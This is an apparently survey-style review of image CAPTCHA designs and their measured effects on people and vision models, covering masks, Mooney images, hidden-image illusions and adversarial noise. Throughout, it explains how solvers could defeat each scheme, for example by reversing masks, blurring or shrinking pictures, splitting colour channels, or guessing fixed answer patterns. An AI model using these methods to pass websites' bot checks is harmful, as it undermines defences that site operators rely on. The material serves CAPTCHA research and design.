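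Datta's thesis has the full study, which the three researchers also published as *Exploiting the human-machine gap in image recognition for designing CAPTCHAs* (2009). The study used 1,050 photographs from 35 easily recognized categories. More than 250 people gave over 4,700 responses. For each response, a person saw a distorted picture and either picked a label from 15 words or said they could not recognize it.

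Datta used three image-matching programs to simulate an attack. The simplest compared the pictures pixel by pixel. Another, based on Earth Mover's Distance, compared their overall mix of colours. The most sophisticated, Integrated Region Matching, divided each picture into regions and compared their colour, texture and shape. Datta counted a program as successful if the right original was among its few closest matches, since an attacker can try several quickly.

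Datta first tested brightness changes, lines drawn across the picture, colour reduction and dithering separately. None of them was enough, because at every strength where people were right more than 90% of the time, at least one of the three programs also did well. The pixel-by-pixel comparison did surprisingly well until he cropped 10–20% off one side of the picture and stretched the rest back to the original size. This hardly affects people's ability to recognise the picture, but it moves almost every pixel.

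The four combinations that he then tested share most of their steps:

1. Reduce the picture to 15 colours.
2. Divide it into regions and dither each one with its own random colours.
3. Draw lines or curves across it.
4. Crop one side by 10–20% and stretch the rest to fit.

In three of the combinations, the regions are random rectangles, and the lines are straight and evenly spaced, straight and randomly spaced, or curved. In the fourth, the regions follow patches of colour in the picture and the lines are wavy. The two strength settings are the number of colours used to dither each region and the number of lines. People found the pictures easier with more colours and harder with more lines.

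Within a limited range of settings, people were right more than 90% of the time and the programs less than 10%, even though Datta counted an attack as successful if any one of the three programs was right. At a few other settings, the programs did better than people. People found parades and vegetables harder to identify than most other subjects in the pictures.

The gap is large, but there is little evidence for any particular setting. Datta's charts cover four combinations, each at ten levels of dithering and ten levels of line noise, for a total of 400 versions. If 4,700 responses were spread evenly, each version would get about 12. One or two mistakes would then determine whether a version reaches 90%, so the general trends are more reliable than the exact boundaries of the good range.

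A more basic limit is that the programs only tried to match pictures to their originals. Datta thought programs that name objects directly were very unlikely to do better. That was reasonable in 2009, but a modern classifier or vision-language model doesn't need the originals. *Machines can't replicate human image recognition, yet* (2009), a press release from Penn State, reported that programs could not recognize the distorted images, which is more than the experiment showed. In the same release, Wang said that machines might one day do as well as people.

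The IMAGINATION website gave visitors a test with two steps. It first showed eight photographs joined into one image of 800 by 600 pixels, with dithering to hide the borders between them, and the visitor had to click near the centre of any one photograph. The visitor then had to choose the right label for a distorted picture from a list of 15. Visitors had to do both steps twice. A program that clicks and chooses at random passes the whole test about once in 210,000 attempts if the site accepts clicks within 25 pixels of a centre.

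That protection made the test harder for people. Datta collected 26,152 clicks from visitors to the public demonstration, one for each internet address to exclude most automated attempts, and about 70% were within 25 pixels of a centre. If people click correctly 70% of the time and name the picture correctly 90% of the time, they pass both rounds only about 40% of the time. The true rate may be higher, since some visitors were probably not trying very hard. In the small early surveys that Wang and colleagues describe, 90% of clicks were accurate even with a tolerance of 15 pixels, and five people named distorted pictures correctly 95% of the time. At those rates, about 73% of people would pass both rounds.

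### How a half-transparent pattern changes edges

The lines in IMAGINATION were not solid black. Datta darkened the pixels under each line by a random factor, which has the same effect as laying a partly transparent black line over the picture. Later designs cover the whole picture with such a pattern. The strength setting is its opacity, $\alpha$, which runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid):

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha M$$

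Here $I$ is the original brightness of a pixel, $M$ is the brightness of the pattern and $I'$ is the result.

Where a black pattern with 40% opacity covers the border between the wall and the door, the wall's brightness falls from 200 to 120 and the door's from 100 to 60, so the difference across the edge shrinks from 100 to 60. The pattern's own border also creates false edges. Where it crosses the wall, covered pixels at 120 lie next to uncovered ones at 200, and this difference of 80 makes the false edge stronger than the covered part of the true edge. With these two brightnesses, that happens at any opacity above one third.

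At an opacity of 50%, the covered wall has a brightness of 100, the same as the uncovered door. Where the pattern covers the wall and its border runs along the side of the door, the true edge disappears. The pattern's colour also affects the false edges. A white pattern at 40% shrinks the true edge to 60, as a black one does, but its false edge is only 22 high on the bright wall and 62 high on the dark door.

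People can usually see past such a pattern, and Jabary and colleagues argue that this is because a visitor easily filters out anything predictable, such as a grid. But a program can exploit the same regularity. If it works out the pattern's position, colour and opacity, it can reverse the formula. For example, dividing the covered wall's brightness of 120 by 0.6 gives back 200. The original brightness remains recoverable at least until the pattern is nearly solid.

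### Circles, diamonds, squares and knits

Jabary and colleagues collected 1,600 pictures from hCaptcha and labelled them by hand. They ran several classifiers on the pictures and found that the misclassified ones contained both faint noise and visible geometric patterns. They imitated the patterns with three masks, made of circles, diamonds and squares, and added one of their own, "knit", in which diamonds overlap. They left out hCaptcha's word overlays, which other researchers had found easy to counter.

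A preliminary search over the settings suggested fixing the density of the shapes at 70 on a scale of 0 to 100 and varying the opacity between roughly 19% and 66%. In the same search, adding small amounts of noise computed from a model's gradients to a mask generally made the results worse.

The main tests used photographs from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished categories. In one test, Jabary and colleagues used only photographs that every model had labelled correctly, so each model started with an Acc@1 of 100%. In another, they shrank about 10,000 photographs to 128 by 128 pixels, a common size for CAPTCHAs, and included those the models got wrong. The table gives the losses in percentage points at 50% opacity. All columns except the last are for full-size photographs.

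| Model | Diamonds, Acc@1 | Squares, Acc@1 | Circles, Acc@1 | Circles, confidence in true label | Circles at 128 by 128 pixels, Acc@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 34.4 | 55.9 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 83.2 |
| EVA02 | 26.3 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 48.0 | 70.2 |
| ResNet | 68.7 | 67.7 | 59.9 | 69.3 | 80.1 |
| ViT-H-14 | 7.4 | 31.5 | 49.4 | 50.1 | 85.6 |
| ViT-L-14 | 11.7 | 26.6 | 29.9 | 42.2 | 67.1 |
| "RoBERTa-B" | 61.1 | 83.9 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
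| "RoBERTa-L" | 25.1 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 91.1 |

The shape of the pattern matters a lot for some models. ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer, did far better with diamonds than with circles. The ResNet was the only model that did worst with diamonds. A designer who knew that a solver used ViT-H-14 would choose circles, but the solver could switch to another model, such as ViT-L-14, a smaller transformer that lost only 29.9 points with the same circles and still labelled 70% of the photographs correctly.

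The masks were much more effective on small pictures. Circles at 50% opacity lowered ViT-H-14's accuracy by 85.6 points at 128 by 128 pixels, compared with 49.4 at full size. Even at 20% opacity, the ResNet's accuracy fell by 63.5 points on the small pictures, compared with 19.7 on full-size photographs. This is probably because a small picture has few clean pixels left between the shapes. The choice of photographs could also explain part of the difference, since the full-size test included only those that were easy for all the models.

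The study's main result, that every model loses more than 50 points of accuracy, depends on image size and mask opacity. With small pictures, circles and squares at 50% opacity were enough to cause this drop. With full-size photographs, three of the seven models in the table lost less than 50 points to circles at that opacity. In another full-size test of five models, circles and squares lowered the accuracy of all five by more than 50 points only at 66% opacity. A website could therefore use a fainter mask with small pictures, but small pictures are also harder for people to recognize, and Jabary and colleagues didn't measure how much harder.

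Confidence usually fell further than accuracy. With circles at 30% opacity, the ResNet's average confidence in the true label dropped by 41 points, while its Acc@1 dropped by 32 and its Acc@5 by 12. At 50% opacity, ViT-L-14's confidence dropped by 42 points and its Acc@1 by 30. The correct label's confidence was so high at the start that it could drop a lot and still be the highest.

Faint masks did not always lower a model's confidence. ViT-H-14's confidence in the true label rose very slightly when diamonds at 20% opacity covered the picture.

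### How much of the picture survives

Jabary and colleagues computed a quality score for the masked pictures instead of testing them on people. At the strongest settings, about 67% opacity, the score was 0.07 for circles, 0.12 for diamonds and squares, and 0.18 for knits. At the 50% opacity in the table above, the score for circles would lie between 0.12 and 0.21. These scores are low, and even the lightest masks scored only about 0.5.

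The score depends on how closely a masked picture resembles its original. A lattice lowers it even if people can easily ignore the lattice, so a low score doesn't prove that people would fail.

The quality scores are still useful for comparing the patterns. At equal opacity, circles always pushed the true label furthest down the models' rankings, but they also changed the pictures the most. At an equal quality score of 0.12, squares pushed the label down by an average of 265 places, circles by 204 and diamonds by 189. Some of the circles' apparent advantage therefore comes from covering or altering more of the picture.

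The most striking case is the knit pattern, which pushed the true label down by only 9 places at a quality score of 0.18, compared with 91 for diamonds and 135 for squares at the same score. The amount of change in a picture, as measured by this score, is evidently a poor guide to how well a distortion works. Jabary and colleagues offer no tested explanation for the difference, so a designer would have to test a new pattern to find out how well it works.

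### Which models the masks defeated

Two of the models in the study, "Apple: ViT-H" and "ViT-H-14", are probably the same one. Their results are identical to the last decimal on every accuracy test, and only their confidence figures for small pictures differ slightly. OpenCLIP, the library that supplied several of the models, distributes Apple's network as ViT-H-14-378-quickgelu, and Jabary and colleagues describe "ViT-H-14" by that same name. The table above lists them as one model.

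The two models named RoBERTa are harder to identify. RoBERTa is a family of text networks, which can't classify photographs by themselves, and the source that Jabary and colleagues cite for it also describes a text model. The most likely candidates are OpenCLIP's CLIP-style models that combine a RoBERTa text network with a vision transformer. The base version uses a small transformer called ViT-B-32, and the large version uses the larger ViT-H-14. However, Jabary and colleagues don't name the image network.

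If this guess is right, the text network only turned the labels into numbers, and Jabary and colleagues were actually testing the masks on two more vision transformers. They included the RoBERTa models because they expected them to be robust, and reported with some surprise that they were not. But a text network's robustness gives little reason to expect an image network to cope with circles. Before citing the 91-point drop for "RoBERTa-L", the largest in the table for small pictures, a reader would need to know which image network produced it.

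The other names also suggest CLIP-style training. For example, OpenAI built ResNet50x64 for CLIP, and it is much larger than the ResNet-50 used in most studies of shape and texture. The models differ in architecture, but if nearly all of them learned from captioned images, their agreement is weaker evidence of how other kinds of solver would perform. The study didn't include any models that answer questions about a picture in sentences or any that were fine-tuned on masked pictures.

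The least encouraging result for a CAPTCHA designer is that the best classifier, EVA01-g-14, correctly labelled 94.4% of the 1,600 hCaptcha pictures with no training on the patterns. This is an average over all the pictures, so its accuracy on the most heavily masked ones may have been lower. Still, the overlays, as hCaptcha used them, stopped this model only about once in 18 pictures. If a puzzle required nine correct answers in a row and the errors were independent, the model would pass about 59% of the time.

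The large drops in the table appeared only when Jabary and colleagues made the patterns denser or more opaque than a real service may be willing to show its visitors. hCaptcha has to keep its pictures easy enough for people, who already failed about a fifth of its easy puzzles and more of its hard ones in the 2023 user study. A stronger mask might widen the gap between people and models, or it might make both fail more often. Finding out would require testing both on the same masked pictures.

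## Removing features so that only the overall arrangement identifies the object

A strong classifier can use whatever parts of a photograph show through a half-transparent mask. A designer can instead delete most of what a classifier might use, including colour, texture, shading and much of the outline, until no small part of the picture is recognisable by itself and only the arrangement of the parts identifies the object.

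*Synthesizing Emerging Images from Photographs* (Yang, Kuo and Chu, 2016) gives a classic example, R. C. James's picture of a Dalmatian sniffing the ground, made of black blotches on white. Viewers see only blotches through a small window, but suddenly see a dog when they look at the whole picture. Mooney images, also made only of black and white patches, work similarly. They are named after the psychologist Craig Mooney, who coloured them by hand in 1957.

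### How people recognise an object from meaningless pieces

Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive wholes, describes several rules by which viewers group separate pieces. Under the rule of continuity, people see pieces that line up as a single line. Under the rule of closure, they see fragments that nearly surround an area as the border of a complete shape. People also fill in missing parts, as Biederman's participants did when the gaps in a drawing fell in the middle of smooth lines.

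Grouping can leave several possible interpretations. In a black and white picture, a border might be the edge of an object or of a shadow, and nothing nearby shows which. The usual explanation is that the viewer makes an early guess, such as "a dog", and uses knowledge of dogs to regroup the rest, so a blotch that looked like a shadow now looks like an ear. Researchers call this feedback because the guess changes how the viewer interprets the pieces that led to it.

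There is good evidence that seeing the original photograph helps people recognize a Mooney image. Reining, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *MooneyMaker*, showed 30 students 54 Mooney images of objects, scenes and faces for 1.5 seconds each and asked them to type what they saw. The students then watched each image fade into its original photograph and back, and took the test again. Their answers improved significantly for every type of Mooney image tested.

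How it helps is less clear. The students may have reinterpreted the patches, or they may have remembered which pattern went with which photograph. Reining and colleagues do not settle the mechanism. Yang and colleagues note that most research on grouping has used simple patterns, so nobody knows exactly how people use grouping to perceive complex objects.

*MI-CAPTCHA* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that feedback is one reason people cope with Mooney images better than neural networks do, an advantage that would make these images a good CAPTCHA. The paper does not test this explanation, for example by comparing networks with and without feedback.

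### Turning a photograph into two tones

To make a Mooney image, a program usually converts a photograph to grey, blurs it, then turns pixels brighter than a threshold white and the rest black. The wall and door from the previous section, with brightnesses of 200 and 100, stay distinct at a threshold of 150. At a threshold of 90, both turn white and the door disappears. If a shadow darkens part of the wall to 120, a threshold of 150 turns that part black, so it merges with the door and creates a false border on the wall.

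MooneyMaker is a free software package that automates these choices. Its simplest method uses a fixed, light blur and sets the threshold at the picture's average brightness. Other methods try many combinations of blur and threshold and compare the edges in each result with the edges in the photograph:

$$L = \frac{d(E_T, E_M) + d(E_M, E_T)}{2}$$

Here $E_T$ is the set of edge pixels in the photograph, $E_M$ is the set in the Mooney image, and $d(A,B)$ is the average distance from a pixel in set $A$ to the nearest pixel in set $B$. Suppose the average distance is 2 pixels from the photograph's edges to the Mooney image's, but 10 pixels in the other direction, because many of the Mooney image's edges are new. Then $L$ is 6. Some of the methods minimize $L$ to preserve edges, and others make it high to disrupt them.

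Disrupting the edges made the images significantly harder to recognise at first sight, but preserving them gave no significant advantage over the simplest method. Reining and colleagues suggest that turning a picture into two tones may lose too much information whatever the settings, or that many of the surviving edges are clutter. Two of them had found in an earlier study that the amount of blur matters more than how the program sets the threshold.

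The students improved most on the disrupted images after seeing the photographs. Even then, they did worse on these images than they had on the others at first sight.

Reining and colleagues scored how close each answer was in meaning to the correct label, so their results don't include a failure rate. For a picture of a waterfall, "plants" scored 0.35 and "river" 0.57. They conclude that Mooney images are generally hard to interpret, even when made with methods meant to keep them recognisable. Vision scientists often want an image that people can't recognise until they have seen the original, but a CAPTCHA needs one that people recognise without help.

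### Emerging images made from photographs

Yang and colleagues designed a method for turning ordinary photographs into pictures like the Dalmatian. Their program finds the main subject and divides it into small patches. It blackens the patches that lie on strong edges and others that it picks to represent the subject's shading.

At this stage, the black patches would still trace the subject's silhouette, so the program breaks the outline into short pieces, then rotates and shifts each one slightly so that software can't simply join the ends. Finally, it copies bits of the subject into the background to make small areas of the image look much alike.

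At each difficulty setting, the lengths of the outline pieces and gaps depend on the subject's size. For a subject that measures 400 pixels from corner to corner, the easy setting keeps 24-pixel pieces of outline with 16-pixel gaps between them, while the hard setting keeps 8-pixel pieces with 32-pixel gaps.

Twenty people each looked at 20 of these images for up to a minute and typed what they saw. They failed on 2.5% of the easy images, 7% of the medium ones and 11% of the hard ones, and took 6 to 11 seconds on average. A neural network named the subject in all 50 test photographs but in none of the emerging versions. An older program that counted small visual features did better, partly because it had only three categories to choose from, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 91% on photographs to 64% on easy images and 52% on hard ones.

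Li and colleagues later tested the same method on different photographs, and people failed on 67.5% of the images. The choice of photographs probably explains much of the difference from Yang and colleagues' results. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works badly when the subject has little texture or when the software picks out the wrong part of the picture. Li and colleagues took most of their photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the subject is often less clear. They were also comparing the method with their own, so they had less reason to find settings that suited it.

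### How MI-CAPTCHA makes its images

MI-CAPTCHA shows four Mooney images and asks the visitor to select all that contain, for example, a tiger. A program called HiMI makes the images from photographs in these steps:

1. A neural network reduces the photograph to one-bit colour, which means two colours. It also makes a version with a few more colours, such as 32. Li and colleagues trained this network to preserve the features that another network extracts from the original photograph.
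2. HiMI treats each connected area of a single colour in the second version as a patch. It records which patches touch in a graph, a network of points and links in which every patch is a point and every link joins two neighbours.
3. The two-colour version determines which patches are content, meaning part of the drawing, and which are blank. Separate software determines which belong to the object and which to the background.
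4. A setting called α controls how much of the object survives, and another called β controls the clutter around it.
5. HiMI colours the content black and the blanks white, or the other way round.

The object's outlines and markings are visible only where a content patch touches a blank one. When HiMI merges a content patch into the blank area around it, the edges between them disappear. α is the share of the object's content patches that HiMI keeps. If a tiger has 40 content patches and α is 0.5, HiMI merges 20 of them and keeps the other 20. The selection is random, so it doesn't depend on which patches people need most, such as those at the corners of an outline.

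The value of β sets how densely content patches cover the background compared with the object. Suppose the tiger has 20 patches left and the background has three times its area. The background should then contain 60 patches at β = 1, 30 at β = 0.5 and none at β = 0. If the photograph's background has too few, HiMI copies the rest from the object. At β = 1, the patches are equally dense in both areas, so the tiger no longer stands out as the busiest part of the picture.

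Li and colleagues' formula for the object's density uses 1 − α, the share of patches removed. This is presumably a mistake, since it would give a density of zero when every patch is kept. It makes no difference at α = 0.5, where half the patches are removed and half are kept.

### How people and models did on MI-CAPTCHA

Li and colleagues asked 120 people to name the objects in HiMI's Mooney images at the easiest setting, α = 1 and β = 0. People were right 93.7% of the time and took 13 seconds. They failed on between 64% and 98% of the images made by five competing methods, including that of Yang and colleagues. There are no human results for lower values of α or higher values of β.

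Li and colleagues tested two object detectors, YOLO and DINO, which draw a box around each object and label it. They first fine-tuned both (trained them further) on Mooney images. YOLO's success rate was 67.3% on COCO photographs and 25.8% on Mooney images made from them. On a collection of animal photographs, the rate fell from 74.8% to 32.4%. DINO's results were within about two percentage points of YOLO's.

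However, the detectors were tested on harder images than the people were. Each of their images had a random α between 0.5 and 1 and a random β between 0 and 1, so many were missing part of the object and had a cluttered background. The detectors had also been trained only on images with α = 1. Their scores of 25% to 32% therefore can't be compared directly with people's 93.7%, and the gap at any one setting could be much smaller.

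People and YOLO also tried the complete four-image puzzle. One to four of the images contained the target, and visitors didn't know how many. Li and colleagues don't give α or β for this test.

| Images containing the target | People who passed | People who failed | Average time for people | YOLO's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 10.5% | 49.2 seconds | 31.3% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 23.7% | 51.5 seconds | 10.5% |
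| 3 | 63.1% | 36.9% | 53.3 seconds | 4.1% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 53.9 seconds | 0% |

Li and colleagues recommend using two target images, because this produced the largest gap between people and YOLO, about 66 points. But if a site always used two, an attacker would soon notice and could have a program pick a pair at random. Four images make only six pairs, so the program would pass 16.7% of the time, more often than YOLO. To prevent this, the site would need to vary the number of targets or show more images.

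The puzzle is also hard for people. At the recommended setting, almost a quarter of them fail, and the average time is over 50 seconds, roughly two to three times as long as people spent on reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles in the 2023 user study.

In a second version of MI-CAPTCHA, users see four red dots on a Mooney image and must identify which ones lie on the object. Li and colleagues tested how well YOLO and Segment Anything, a general program for separating objects from backgrounds, could mark the object's area. The overlap between the marked and true areas fell from over 97% on photographs to 22% on Mooney images for YOLO and 10% for Segment Anything. There are no human results for this version.

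The main gap in the evidence is that the study barely tested vision-language models. Li and colleagues show one example in which OpenAI's GPT-4V, a model from 2023, failed to name a tiger in a Mooney image. A site would need to know how current models do on a large set of such images.

### Scenes that hide a larger picture

Some images contain two pictures at different scales, like Lu and colleagues' teapot made out of a city. Up close, a viewer might see a forest with realistic trees and shadows, but from a distance the light and dark areas form a word or a face. The small pieces are recognizable, but they aren't the answer to the puzzle.

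*IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds a CAPTCHA from such images. The method gives an image generator a picture of a simple word or a famous object, along with a description such as "huge forest". The generator then produces a forest whose light and dark areas follow the original picture. It makes 50 versions, and the program keeps the one least similar to the original, on the assumption that this will be hardest for a model to recognise.

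In a test with ten people and five images of each type, participants identified 83% of the hidden words and 88% of the hidden pictures. With so few images, a single unusually hard one could shift either figure considerably. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro identified nothing in 30 images. The scoring was strict, so a model had to name a particular bridge, for example, rather than just say "bridge".

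The finished puzzle offers four answers: the name of the hidden content, the description used to generate the scene, and two longer descriptions of the scene. Ding and colleagues added the longer descriptions to mislead models, and both models chose one every time. Twenty of 23 people passed at the first attempt. Those who failed mostly recognised a television character but didn't know its name.

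The bait may also reveal the correct answer. If three of the four answers describe a forest, a program can pick the remaining one without looking at the picture. Ding and colleagues didn't test this, or whether blurring or shrinking the picture would help a model.

### Whether shrinking or blurring reveals the hidden picture

Shrinking a picture replaces each block of pixels with one pixel of the block's average brightness. Suppose a hidden letter has an average brightness of 110 and its surroundings 140, while leaves and branches make individual pixels vary by about 60. At full size, that variation hides the difference of 30. If a program shrinks the picture to a tenth of its width and height, each new pixel averages 100 old ones. The variation would fall to about 6 if neighbouring pixels varied independently, so the letter would stand out. Real leaves cover many pixels, so the variation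 falls less than this, but a program can shrink the picture further.

In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested eleven vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, on 112 generated scenes with hidden words or objects. When asked directly, the models identified between 0% and 5.4% of the hidden content. After a program shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, they identified 91% to 100%. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because a model that answered wrongly could be asked a follow-up question that named the hidden content. Asking a model to zoom out in its reply made almost no difference. Changing the brightness and contrast of one sample picture didn't help either.

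Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, used newer models and harder material. They hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in realistic scenes and in noise textures such as stripes and dots. Their method filters out fine detail, shrinks the picture and places it on a white background. It does this at three strengths, because the strength needed depends on the size of the characters. The model receives all three versions along with the original. The table shows the percentage of hidden text that each model read correctly.

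| Model | Scenes, original only | Scenes, with filtered and shrunken versions | Noise, original only | Noise, with filtered and shrunken versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 50.2 | 9.3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2 | 56.6 | 25.8 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 58.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.9 | 69.8 | 28.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8 | 77.2 | 16.7 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4 | 82.4 | 20.0 | 88.6 |

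Newer models were therefore no better than older ones at finding the hidden text in unprocessed scenes, but simple processing revealed much of it. Some of the remaining errors have little to do with the illusion, since GPT-5.2 read only 77% of the largest characters, many of them Chinese, even when they were plain black on white. An attacker would not need an expensive model or much computing power, because the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B did better than GPT-5.2 on the processed pictures, and the extra versions increased its time per picture only from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

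With no time limit, ten people read about 99% of the hidden text. Tu and colleagues had already removed the 5.5% of images whose characters were unrecognisable, and a website would have to do the same. All ten people squinted or moved back from the screen without being told to. When each image appeared for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60%. So people seem to solve these puzzles largely by removing fine detail, which a program can also do.

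The solver doesn't have to know the right amount of blur in advance. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, gave a CLIP-based system seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one, one with stronger contrast and one showing only edges. The system learned how much weight to give each version, and matched or exceeded human accuracy at recognising digits, clothes and animals hidden in scenes.

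They also trained it to detect hateful words and symbols hidden in pictures. Without training, its accuracy with any single filter was at most about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the original pictures alone raised accuracy to 79.5%, and training on all seven versions raised it to 93.2%.

Since such simple processing works on similar images, the zero scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are weak evidence that IllusionCAPTCHA would stop a determined attacker. Blurring should be less useful against Mooney images. It can reveal a hidden word because the word is still present in the scene's light and dark areas, but no filter can restore the shading and the part of the outline that a Mooney image has lost. A solver has to infer the object from what is left.

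### Letters built from symbols and cut or overlapping writing

ASCII art uses keyboard characters to draw larger shapes, such as a column of vertical bars for the stem of an L. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) generated 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 ASCII fonts. Models received each string either as text or as a picture.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the other models never read a whole string correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, reading 0.16% of the strings in pictures correctly. Its answers were about 55% similar to the correct strings, compared with 28% for GPT-5.2, so both models identified some of the characters. Reading a whole string is a demanding test, since someone who read each character correctly 95% of the time would still fail on 40% of ten-character strings.

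Chong did not measure how often people misread the strings, and expects fine-tuning to solve the task eventually. An attacker may not need a neural network. Because the fonts are public, a program could draw every letter and digit in every font and look for matches, much as a program could look up the photographs in PIX. Shrinking the images might also work, since one of the noise textures that Tu and colleagues used was made of tiny keyboard symbols.

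Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in half and joined halves from different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", in half, coloured one half red and the other green, and overlaid them. Ten people read all the idioms and words correctly.

The highest score on the idioms was 5.2%, which Claude Opus 4.1 reached when the question explained how the characters had been combined. GPT-5 did best on the English words, with 20%. Both models date from August 2025, so a solver in late 2026 could well do better.

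Some words were much harder for models than others. Across all models and prompts, no attempt at "hardware" succeeded, but 56% of attempts at "keyboard" did. People noticed no such difference. A solver that can skip puzzles could therefore wait for an easy word.

The idioms would suit only visitors who read Chinese. The English words have a more basic weakness, because a program can process a picture in other ways than blurring it. If it uses only each pixel's red value, red letters on a white background almost disappear, because red and white both have a high red value, and the green letters remain. Using only the green values leaves the red letters in the same way. Zhang and colleagues report no test of this, but a program could separate most of the two halves of the word in a single step, while visitors with red-green colour blindness might be unable to separate them.

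## Adding noise computed from a model's own gradients

Every distortion described so far is based on a guess about which cues classifiers need. A designer who has a copy of a classifier can instead calculate which changes to a picture will mislead it most. These changes, together called an adversarial perturbation, usually look like faint coloured noise.

The designer computes the noise from the classifier's gradient. For each number that makes up the picture, the gradient gives how much the classifier's error would grow if that number rose slightly. The designer uses this to change the picture in ways that increase the error, leaving the network's weights fixed. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train a network, but they adjust the weights to reduce the error.

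### One step in the worst direction

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its true label, $J$ measures the classifier's error and $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of that error with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount, $\epsilon$.

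A simplified classifier shows how such small changes add up. Suppose it has only two labels, dog and cat, and computes dog's lead over cat as a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.001, ignoring plus and minus signs, and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The method lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one, so each change reduces dog's lead:

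$$\frac{8}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 4.7$$

If the classifier's confidence in "dog" was 0.95, the score for "dog" was 2.94 higher than the score for "cat". The change lowers that difference to −1.78, so the confidence in "dog" drops to about 0.14 and the classification changes to "cat".

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the lead, because about half of its changes would favour dog and half cat, and they would nearly cancel out. With weights all of the same size, the lead would typically shift by 0.012, almost 400 times less than with the computed noise.

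### DeepCAPTCHA: noise that survives a filter

Real classifiers are not simple weighted sums, but a single step still makes many of them misclassify images. In *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017) found that a single step changed a convolutional network's answer on 97.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. However, a 5-by-5-pixel median filter restored the correct label for 60.8% of the altered pictures. The wrong labels were also often close in meaning to the correct ones, such as "cellular telephone" for a handheld computer.

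The noise was even easier to remove from white handwritten digits on a black background, where turning every pixel fully black or fully white undid it 97.6% of the time. Mooney images presumably have the same weakness, since any faint grey noise stands out against their pure black and white.

DeepCAPTCHA builds the filter into the way it makes each picture:

1. Choose a wrong label at random, such as "tandem bicycle" for a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog.
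2. Change every number in the picture by a small step that makes the wrong label more likely. Repeat until the classifier gives that label with a confidence of at least 0.8.
3. Apply the median filter and classify the picture again. If the true label returns, increase the step size and go back to step 2.
4. Stop when the filtered picture no longer gets its true label.

The formula for step 2 is almost the same as before, but it has a minus sign because the designer now wants to reduce the error measured against the wrong label:

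$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{\text{wrong}})\big)$$

In the sheepdog example, the classifier began with 0.67 confidence in the right label and ended with 0.98 confidence in "tandem bicycle". After filtering, it classified the picture as "chainlink fence". The process took about one second per picture on a desktop computer, so a busy site would need many machines or a stock of pictures made in advance.

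The visitor sees the noisy picture and picks the one that shows the same kind of object from 12 others. The 12 never include a picture with the wrong label that the noise is designed to produce.

Osadchy and colleagues required that a program pass no more than 1.5% of the time. They tried seven kinds of filter, and none restored the true label for more than 0.3% of pictures. The median filter's score of 0% was guaranteed because the method keeps adding noise until that filter fails. Three other convolutional networks correctly classified 56% to 61% of the clean photographs but at most 0.1% of the noisy ones.

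These tests counted only a network's first choice among 1,000 labels, but a solver just has to rank the true label above the other 11 answers. In the sheepdog example, the true label was apparently 214 places behind the wrong one. At that rank, it would come above 11 random labels about 7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Osadchy and colleagues don't report the true labels' ranks for the full set of pictures, so the noise may have left some high enough for a solver to find.

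They also simulated an attacker who takes other photographs of lions, computes the noise that would make the classifier label each one a rooster, and subtracts that noise from the puzzle picture. This worked in only 3 of 1,200 attempts with lions, but it worked on all 200 pictures of the handwritten digit 1. Pictures of lions vary much more than pictures of the digit 1, so noise computed for one lion picture rarely matches the noise on another.

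In a usability test, 472 people recruited online each solved ten puzzles. With 12 answers to choose from, they were right 86.7% of the time and took 7.7 seconds on average. If a site required two correct answers in a row, about 75% of people would pass, taking about 15 seconds, and a program that guessed would pass 0.7% of the time. The human pass rate only just meets Osadchy and colleagues' own standard of usability. They excluded 182 of the 4,720 answers, mostly slow ones or those from people who got almost everything wrong, so the true pass rate could be a little lower.

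The noise may not have caused most of these mistakes. People were right 89.2% of the time with eight answers to choose from and 74.4% with 20, so the number of choices affected accuracy. The study reports no results for the same puzzles without noise, so the two effects can't be separated.

### Getting the same error with less noise

DeepCAPTCHA picks its target from the wrong labels at random, and some of them take a lot of noise to reach. In *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Litman and Hajaj (2026) altered a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog until a classifier labelled it a sea lion, which took 175 steps and a noise setting of 0.145. Getting the label "hognose snake" took only 76 steps and a setting of 0.025. A "nearby" label here means one that is near in the classifier's scores, since a snake looks nothing like a dog to a person.

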